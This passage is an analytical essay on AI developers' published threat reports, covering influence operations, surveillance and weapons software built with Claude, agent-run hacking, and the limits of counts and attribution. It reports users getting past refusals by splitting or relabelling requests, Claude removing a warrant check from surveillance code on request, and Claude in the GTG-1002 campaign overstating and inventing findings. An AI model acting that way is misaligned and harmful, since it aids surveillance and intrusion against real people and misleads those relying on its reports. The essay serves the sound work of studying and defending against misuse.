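# AI developers' threat reports as evidence of real-world misuse

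## How a developer finds misuse and turns it into a public report

A threat report is an AI developer's public account of misuse that it found on its own models and acted against. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published them since February 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, since March 2025. The reports describe hackers, fraudsters, propagandists, security services that watch dissidents, and engineers who write software for weapons. Much of what the public knows about how such people use commercial AI comes from these two series.

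A report consists mostly of case studies, each on one operation or one linked group of accounts. Many describe influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic gives each group of misusers it tracks a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number. Both companies also describe their safeguards, including the model's refusals, the filters around it, account monitoring and bans.

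### The two series

OpenAI's first report covered hackers with ties to states. A year later, Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had been the first AI lab to publish such reports. Their report collected unrelated cases, and OpenAI kept that format for a while. It used the same title for reports in June 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and published another collection in October 2025.

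Then the reports got narrower. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers a single theme and two groups of accounts. In August, OpenAI published on a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia (covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*), and on a self-described institute that Russian operators were promoting. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one Russian operation and one Iranian one.

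Anthropic has published less often and at greater length. It released reports in March, August and November 2025, then *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. The 2026 report spans seven areas, from hacking to biological research. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so a reader might learn of one anywhere from weeks to nine months later.

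### From a tip to a published case

Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* describes its team's work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. One case in the September 2026 report, GTG-04001, went through all six. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. The user supplied topics and pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that read like the work of a Central African journalist.

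The team gets leads from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. A lead only identifies an account worth examining. In this case, Anthropic says it first identified the network through a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. This probably means Anthropic's own systems had not flagged an account that was producing state propaganda every day.

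Single requests are hard to judge, because a request to tidy up a radio script looks much the same whoever owns the radio station. That is the obvious reason for the approach described in the October collection of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Some people exploit this difficulty. An Iranian user who was building malware split the work into small web-development jobs that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards did worse against these smaller requests.

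Once investigators have a lead, they try to reconstruct the operation from what the account holder typed, what the model wrote back, any uploaded files, and the account's technical data. In the Bangui case, they found employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and a scoring system for staff articles, which the user ran through Claude to decide whom to keep and whom to fire. They also found forged letters from the Gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence, and files on opposition politicians. An outsider probably couldn't have learned any of this from the broadcasts.

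The reconstruction is incomplete, though. Anthropic characterises the content from a sample of the activity. It also infers, from templates and standing instructions that the user repeatedly pasted in, that most of the planning took place offline, so the record starts partway through. Misusers also exaggerate. In a Malaysian case, the operator's own dashboard showed millions of artificial views for one official's account, a figure that Anthropic could not verify. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October 2026 report used ChatGPT mainly to write up their work for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Such documents are very useful to investigators, but people who report to a superior have good reason to inflate their successes.

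Investigators also try to judge uplift, which is how much more a person achieved with the model than the same person would have without it. They observe only what the person achieved with the model. An uplift trial also measures what people achieve without it, by comparing people given a model with similar people not given it.

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation, usually with a stated level of confidence. Developers base it on language, choice of targets, technical traces and overlap with other people's findings. Sometimes a single trace provides much of the evidence. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of Chinese-speaking hackers, the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages that security firms were already tracking. Often the evidence supports only a broad attribution. OpenAI's June 2026 report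 places its two groups of accounts "likely" in China, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators of one group belonged to.

For the radio case Anthropic goes a good deal further. It describes the user as the local media coordinator of Politology, formerly the influence branch of the Wagner Group, and calls the whole thing a Russian state-directed operation. The link between the user and Politology rests on the account's activity and on the outside researchers, who confirmed the identities of the people involved. The link between Politology and the Russian state rests almost wholly on work by others:

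- All Eyes On Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) draws on 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents and dates the takeover by the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, to December 2023.
- IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) quotes a draft strategy in which the network expects "assistance from the SVR". This is evidence of help, which is weaker than control.
- Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* has a first-hand witness, a journalist who described the cash payments and the hidden intermediaries before going into exile.

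This evidence is strong by the standards of the field, but it is somewhat circular. All Eyes On Wagner sent the tip and also supplied much of the confirmation, so it and Anthropic are not two independent sources for Russian state control. Anthropic also gives no confidence level for this attribution, though it does for others in the same report. For example, it says with "low confidence" that a Chinese operator was a contractor for state security and not an officer of it.

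Disruption, the fourth step, means banning the accounts. Anthropic removed the Bangui account and the organisation it belonged to.

The developer then uses the findings to improve its safeguards. Anthropic built automated detections around the operation's "behavioral signatures", its recurring habits of prompting and formatting. The case also showed how the user got around Claude's refusals and objections. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, which the user wanted so that security forces would act against them, the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the staff scores, the user relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept scoring. Detections based on habits will presumably catch the same people working in the same way, but they may miss someone who rewrites the templates.

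The last step is sharing the findings, partly through a public report. Developers also pass on indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let other companies look for the same attacker. Published case studies tend to follow a fixed layout. OpenAI, for example, sorts its hacking case under the headings actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact. For influence operations, OpenAI and Anthropic both measure impact on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories run from posts that stay within one community on one platform to the widest public exposure. Anthropic put the radio operation in Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and other local outlets carried it. The rating describes the channels the content travelled through, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many people listened or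 how many believed what they heard. The developer alone decides which cases to publish.

### What the developer can and cannot see

A social media company usually finds an influence operation after its posts are already circulating. An AI developer can find it while the operators are still drafting, and people tell a chatbot things they would never post. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks to hide, but named their own institutions and job titles in conversation. One of the Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report had ChatGPT polish a work report on how to run fake Facebook personas, including backup accounts in case the platform detected them. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that in October, the operators' updates to their bosses exposed campaigns that nobody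 had previously tied to Russia.

A developer can't directly see how output is used after it leaves the platform. Anthropic says its visibility into an influence operation ends once the operation is live. After that, its investigators depend on open-source research, data from other companies and press reports, which are roughly the sources an outside researcher starts with.

A developer is equally unable to see work done on other companies' models. The hackers in OpenAI's October 2025 case looked into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. Misuse is even harder to detect on models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, because no company sees the traffic. OpenAI notes that the Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" (the strategy's own term) favours such models.

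OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how little of an operation a developer can sometimes see. The inquiry began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed famous scholars as its experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. None of the articles on the site came from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI could see its users writing the posts, but it had to study the institute from the outside. It could not determine how a handful of real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute were connected to the operators in Russia.

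A developer also keeps little record of some traffic through its own models, because some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store the content of prompts and answers. Anthropic describes a platform that used such a service to give dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The case surfaced in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on virus research. The platform's developers did their own programming through other accounts that did not have zero data retention, which is presumably how Anthropic could describe how the platform worked.

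A sentence like "the actor used our model mainly for editing" may therefore describe the operation accurately, or it may equally mean that the actor did the rest of the work elsewhere.

### What a ban stops

A banned person can return to the model under another name. The people behind the virus-research platform were back within days of losing their accounts, and within weeks they were using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Their customers kept reaching Claude through the zero-retention route. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news had rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI (2025) reassessed an operation called Stop News that it had already exposed in October 2024.

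A misuser who loses access has to make some effort to return, and how much the interruption hurts them depends on what they used the model for. A radio station needs new scripts every morning, so the Bangui operation lost something it used daily, though it kept its transmitter, staff and contracts. Someone who used the model to write software still has that software after losing access.

GTG-50027 is the clearest example. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three Malian mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice traffic, and writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records,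 but Claude removed the warrant check from the dossier component at the subscriber's request.

The platform writes those dossiers with local models on the agency's own premises, not with Claude, and the agency had already deployed it when Anthropic banned the consultant. Anthropic says the ban disrupted the software and design work but not the deployment, although its case study is headed "Disrupting a national mass interception and surveillance platform". The consultant will have to find another model or write the next version by hand. Anthropic also lost its only view of the project when it closed the account. It can describe how the consultant designed the dossier generator, but it can't find out on its own whose numbers the agency has entered since.

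## What the reports show people doing with the models

The published cases sort fairly well by what the model was doing for the banned person, which also affects how much the ban hurts. Some people used a model to write and translate. Others had it build software, which then ran without it. A third group had it carry out the operation, for example by running commands inside a victim's network. Many cases mix these roles, but the developer's evidence differs for each. When the model wrote text, the developer rarely learns who read it after it left the platform. When the model built software, the developer has seen the code but often not how it was used. When the model itself broke into a network, the developer's logs record much of the break-in.

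### Writing and translation

Scams are the clearest example, since a scammer has to write a lot of fluent, patient messages, often in a foreign language. Three of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams, and at least two of those are romance scams. In June 2025, OpenAI had described a job scam and a scheme to place people in remote IT jobs under false identities. The organisers of the IT scheme automated résumé writing, tailoring each résumé to a job description. Other users, possibly their contractors, used ChatGPT to help with the application tasks and to draft what looked like messages to the organisers about pay. A fraudster could write one such résumé unaided, so the model mainly helps them produce more of them.

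Translation can let operators do new things as well as increase their output. Anthropic describes an operator who worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and spent several days trying to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect and translated incoming replies. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for slips in dialect and military vocabulary. It declined some requests, including ones for covert interrogation. The operator could not have held these conversations alone. But a state security service could have hired an interpreter, so the model may have helped such a service less than it helped the individual.

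Ben Nimmo, who now co-writes OpenAI's reports, devised the Breakout Scale for influence operations in 2020.

| Category | What puts an operation there | A case with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts stay in one community on one platform | Batches of 50 tweets praising Kenya's energy minister |
| 2 | Several platforms without a breakout, or several communities on one platform | A French advertising agency's fake news sites |
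| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fake news videos for rural Bangladesh |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the message | The Bangui radio operation |
| 5 | Celebrities amplify it, in Nimmo's original version | Russia's "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or includes a call for violence | None in Anthropic's September 2026 report or OpenAI's October one |

Most operations score low. None of the first five that OpenAI reported scored above a 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Few have since. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful breakout for a Chinese campaign against American data centres.

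"Dark Clark" is the first influence operation that OpenAI has rated Category 5. Its Russian operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented director called Mia Clark. The center employed real people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operation mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the rating to the fact-checks and official denials that followed. In Ecuador, the operators circulated fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a state water company employee claimed that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which is good evidence that the claim spread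 far enough to worry officials but weak evidence of how many people believed it.

ChatGPT played a rather small part in this campaign. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use it for campaign content. They did use it for forged "leaked" documents and audio scripts, some of which circulated (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They also asked ChatGPT about Politology, the Wagner successor that Anthropic connects to the Bangui radio operation, far more than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific group.

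The Iranian operation in the same report, "Bogus Bylines", got a 4. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk reports that almost 100 pieces appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but these attracted few likes or replies, so any audience the operation had came mostly from the real publications that ran its articles.

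Anthropic traced GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. LKM used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It gave the sites matching X accounts and added more than 250 fake commenters. Claude rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. The network produced far more text than OpenAI saw from "Dark Clark", but Anthropic put it in Category Two, with little sign of real readers.

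Anthropic says it disrupted the network before it could build an audience, but that can only partly explain the lack of readers. LKM registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had months to find readers. Producing text was probably never the main obstacle to finding them. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content, and Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that operations relying on mass-produced AI content got minimal engagement.

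The numbered ratings are less precise than they look. In 2024 OpenAI gave the Russian operation Stop News a 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". When OpenAI checked again in 2025, the main X account of the operation's African brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Anthropic put a Malaysian network in Category Two because the network had spread across several platforms without reaching authentic communities. It put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three, even though it had found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

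The scale also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that it suits campaigns that seek virality. An actor whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates had Claude ghost-write testimony on Sudan for the UN Human Rights Council, where a few dozen diplomats might be the whole intended audience. Anthropic's summary of trends says the testimony was delivered in a live session, but its case study says only that this was the goal. Even if the speakers did deliver it, nobody has shown that it changed a vote. More generally, DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the number and quality of campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

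### Building tools

The developer has firmer evidence about software, because it has seen the product. The Malian interception platform is one of several surveillance systems in Anthropic's September report. Two linked Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts to build tools around "Arman", a case-management system in which each person's file holds their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and an "action" tab. One unit released a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested people's identities from social networks. The other analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. That unit also claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year.

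Claude refused the explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic concedes that it accepted many of the requests for surveillance software. As with the radio scripts, the harm depended mostly on who the customer was.

The same report has six cases on conventional weapons, which Anthropic calls a new category of misuse since November 2025. In four of them, people used Claude on the weapons systems themselves:

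- A cell in northern Yemen worked on guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several Claude instances at once and gave each a role, such as programmer, researcher or reviewer.
- A freelance team in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones, designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval.
- A Chinese defence researcher built a suite of about 16 modules for planning attacks on radar and air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
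- Another user in China drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo system, plus a proposal of more than 200 pages.

The remaining two cases concern procurement and intelligence gathering.

The Yemeni cell got as far as a live test of a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since the cell came back to Claude within hours to find out why. The Russian team loaded code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm in simulation. Its claims of funding from the Ministry of Defence are unverified. Anthropic says that all these people already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. The cases support the claim that Claude did engineering work for weapons programmes, but they don't show that this work made a programme succeed or that a novice could have run one.

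### Carrying out the operation

In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a criminal who had used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, went through stolen financial records to work out what a victim could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Three months later Anthropic reported on GTG-1002, a suspected state espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the hacking with little supervision.

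GTG-20006, from the September 2026 report, is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state hacking group. It mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments and makers of military drones. AI agents set up the phishing campaigns, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it evaded them.

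Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations as targets, but that figure includes planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks. The confirmed thefts are a better guide. The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic concludes from the malware rewriting that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, but then makes the much weaker claim that attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory".

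GTG-50029 was, as far as Anthropic can tell, a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked. The hacktivist's agents took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including some that listed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. The case is probably the best evidence in either series that an individual can now do what used to take a team, though Anthropic can't say how this individual would have fared without a model.

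People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, which Anthropic lists as choosing targets, working out how to profit and reviewing results. In GTG-20006, a human made each targeting decision and otherwise mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied victims' files with nobody involved. The hacktivist's agents worked alone for longer stretches. Several of the most serious break-ins in the report came from operations where a human directed every step, so more autonomy did not reliably mean more damage.

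### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show how common any of this is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who misused the models heavily or openly.

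The analysis summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, which gave 13,873 observations. It also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Because the components are added and not multiplied, an account can score fairly high without a victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and, as the analysis states, doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

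| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% |

So most of these people were preparing attacks. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move through a network they had already entered, which is the kind of activity the case studies mostly describe. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

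The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as growing danger, but allow that better detection may have contributed. Their other figures changed much less. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed about the same. Looking up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, automated data theft rose by 6.2%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. The share at medium risk or above may have risen so much because many accounts were just below the threshold and a small rise in scores pushed them over it. The shift towards live operations looks real but modest. The study can't support its further claim that the number of people misusing AI for hacking is growing, because the number of bans also depends on how hard Anthropic looked.

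### Old playbooks, cheaper labour

OpenAI and Anthropic sum up their evidence in ways that seem to conflict. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that the people it had banned "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. A year later Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals.

The reports agree on technique. Anthropic says that the attacks in its report are familiar ones, such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that none depended on an entirely new method. The French-speaking hacktivist did exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find unknown vulnerabilities in security products, but finding and exploiting new flaws is an old method. Anthropic also claims that one person can now run many familiar attacks at once. OpenAI makes a milder version of this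 claim with the word "faster".

Models improved a lot in the intervening year, so the milder account's earlier date must explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic had published the 17-organisation extortion case two months before OpenAI's remark. In October 2026, OpenAI still wrote that its Russian and Iranian cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier, as Antoniuk reports.

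The type of case explains more of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's conclusions. OpenAI's 2026 verdict is about propaganda, while Anthropic's claim about the labour gap is about hacking. In its propaganda cases, Anthropic also describes people adding models to pipelines they were already running, and content that mostly drew little authentic engagement. The companies' findings on hacking are also closer outside the case studies. The typical account among the 832 was used to write and disguise malware, which fits OpenAI's description of old work done faster.

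The remaining possible explanation is the product. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied misused Claude Code, which can act on a computer, whereas OpenAI's published cases mostly involve people asking ChatGPT for text or code. An agent that runs commands saves its user far more labour than a chatbot that suggests them. Yet within the study, people who used only the chat interface had much the same risk scores as people who used only the coding agent. This counts somewhat against the product explanation, although the scores include intent and potential impact, so they don't measure hours saved. A fairer test would compare people misusing OpenAI's own coding agent with people misusing Claude Code over the same months, but neither company has published such a comparison.

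## Which cases are published and whether outsiders can check them

Neither company publishes a representative sample of the misuse it finds. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it identified. This selection suits defenders, who mostly need to hear about new methods, but it makes the number of published cases hard to interpret.

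### What a count of cases depends on

The number of published cases can double with no change in misuse if the developer gets better at detecting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run 1,000 abusive operations on a model in one year. The developer detects 200 of them (20%), fully investigates 20 and publishes 10. The next year people again run 1,000 operations, but better filters double the detection rate to 40%. The developer then detects 400 and, if the other proportions hold, fully investigates 40 and publishes 20.

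The number of published cases is a product:

published cases = operations × share detected × share investigated × share published

A reader sees only the number of published cases, not the four terms on the right of the equation. Ten cases could equally come from 500 operations and a 40% detection rate, which would mean misuse had halved. Staffing may matter most in practice. A team that can finish only 20 investigations a year will publish about 10 cases whether misuse doubles or halves. So a count of cases can't show a trend or a rate.

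The mix of published cases is also unreliable if the developer prefers novel ones. For example, if 5 of 20 investigated operations used autonomous agents, and the developer published all 5 plus 5 of the other 15, agents would feature in half of the published cases but only a quarter of the investigated ones. This matters for Anthropic's claims that AI directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the hacking operations in its report, and that the autonomous way of working it documented in November 2025 has spread to "every class of actors we investigated". The claim about spread holds up fairly well, because one state group, one criminal and one hacktivist are enough to support it. The majority in the report is little evidence about hackers in general. Even Anthropic's much broader study of 832 banned accounts covers only people it caught.

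A developer's findings also depend on where it looks and who sends it tips. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its report from outsiders. All Eyes On Wagner tipped it off about the Bangui radio station, and OpenAI told it about the Kenyan tweets after noticing that a banned user had returned to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic found LKM's fake news sites while already investigating influence operations in the region.

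An absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and points to their safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but the public can't use the Mythos models at all, and Anthropic would also have found no cases if hackers had learned to evade detection.

In one case, Anthropic does give the kind of figure needed to calculate a rate. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have been used for harm. Because the review covered a defined population and period, repeating it every few months would show a trend, at least among accounts that Anthropic can link to such institutions.

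### GTG-1002 and the missing indicators

Outsiders have also questioned whether they can check individual cases, most prominently GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved each move to the next stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

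Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90% figure is less precise than it looks, because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests and doesn't say what it counted as a unit of work. The figure also leaves out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the software framework that directed Claude and that this was the hardest part. Klein thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. Press coverage blurred the figures further.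 The CyberScoop article opens by saying that Claude helped "breach at least 30 different organizations", which counts every target as a victim.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had given no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable by defenders. The Stack collected harsher verdicts, including one consultant's "90% Flex 10% Value". A hacker known as djnn complained there that Anthropic had left out the domain names, file fingerprints and tools that such reports normally list, so readers could verify very little. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted it to publish prompts, code samples and failures as well. Without them, Easterly argued, nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could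 have done.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that regulators would drive open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it also had a stake in the argument.

Beaumont and Anthropic largely agree about the techniques. Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and it claimed novelty because a model had operated them. The missing indicators are the more serious problem. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to share them with the general public. This helps the defenders who received them, but everyone else still has only Anthropic's word that the campaign happened.

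The attribution has the same weakness. Anthropic's report names China without giving the evidence. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of it: overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, targets that would interest the Ministry of State Security, and operators who kept office hours, took weekends off and paused for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had more evidence that it couldn't disclose.

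Anthropic's September 2026 report is a clear improvement because many of its case studies include indicators that anyone can use. For GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio behind more than 20 deceptive dating apps, Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and the names of apps. For LKM, it publishes a sample of the fake news sites and the technical identifier that ties them to a single account. But the case study of GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who targeted roughly fifty organisations, has no such list.

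Outsiders can also use indicators to verify only part of a case. They can confirm that the dating apps existed and shared infrastructure. But the case is alarming because Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones over two weeks, and only Anthropic has the logs of those conversations. An independent reviewer would need to see at least a sample of them to check the model's part in the operation.

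### A developer with a stake in the subject

OpenAI's June 2026 report raised a different suspicion, that a company might choose cases that suit its business. One group of banned accounts, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", had used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X alongside links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. A second group, "Tech and Tariffs", made cartoons criticising US trade policy. It was linked to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

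OpenAI is itself trying to build data centres on a huge scale, which its report never mentions. Two months after the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "people hate data centers" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*). When the report came out, investors and Republican politicians had been claiming for weeks that China was behind local opposition to data centres, and a House committee chairman had just asked the FBI and two presidential advisers for a briefing on it.

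OpenAI didn't exaggerate the effect. It put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale. Its report gives no category for the data-centre campaign but says there was no meaningful breakout. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* gives the two ratings as 1 and 2, so the data-centre campaign presumably got the 2. Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the operation succeeded.

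Several journalists nevertheless pointed to the company's interest. CyberScoop called OpenAI "not a neutral party", while noting that the company's report doesn't blame foreign propaganda for the opposition. The Next Web (2026) called the timing convenient, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the findings a "convenient narrative" for companies that want more power for their data centres. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had made a broader version of this argument about OpenAI's June 2025 report in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*. She wrote that such reports cast OpenAI as a defender against China, which helps its lobbying in Washington and draws attention away from its responsibility for supplying the tool.

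Nimmo's caveat answers the charge that OpenAI overstated the campaign, but nothing in OpenAI's report or the remarks reporters quoted answers the charge of self-interest.

The facts themselves look sound. Independent researchers also found little Chinese involvement in the debate. Darren Linvill, who helps run a centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, says "We haven't found much" in NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The analytics firm Graphika followed the subject across several platforms for a year and concluded that Americans were leading the online opposition, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. The company also stressed that the foreign campaign flopped, which it probably would not have done if it mainly wanted to discredit its opponents.

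The company's interest is easier to see in which case it chose and how it framed it. The campaign had almost no audience, and OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts or posts it involved. The same operators also harassed Chinese dissidents. The second group spread antisemitic tropes and asked ChatGPT to outline a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. OpenAI could have written mainly about Chinese contractors who harass dissidents and treated data centres as secondary, but it put the American AI debate in the title. In its defence, an OpenAI official said this appeared to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen using its models to interfere in the data-centre debate, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

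The caveats did little to restrain the political response. In a statement the same day, the House Select Committee on China (Moolenaar, 2026) repeated OpenAI's finding of no authentic engagement and accepted that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres, but accused the Chinese Communist Party of working to divide Americans. Masley (2026) complained in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that by August people were sharing such reports as if they were conclusive evidence of a significant Chinese effect.

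Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest in one of the seven areas its 2026 report covers. That area is the "illicit distillation" of Claude, in which rival companies secretly collect Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counts this as misuse and accuses seven Chinese labs of it. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The figures may well be right, but Anthropic is accusing competitors largely on the basis of its own logs.

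### What outsiders have confirmed

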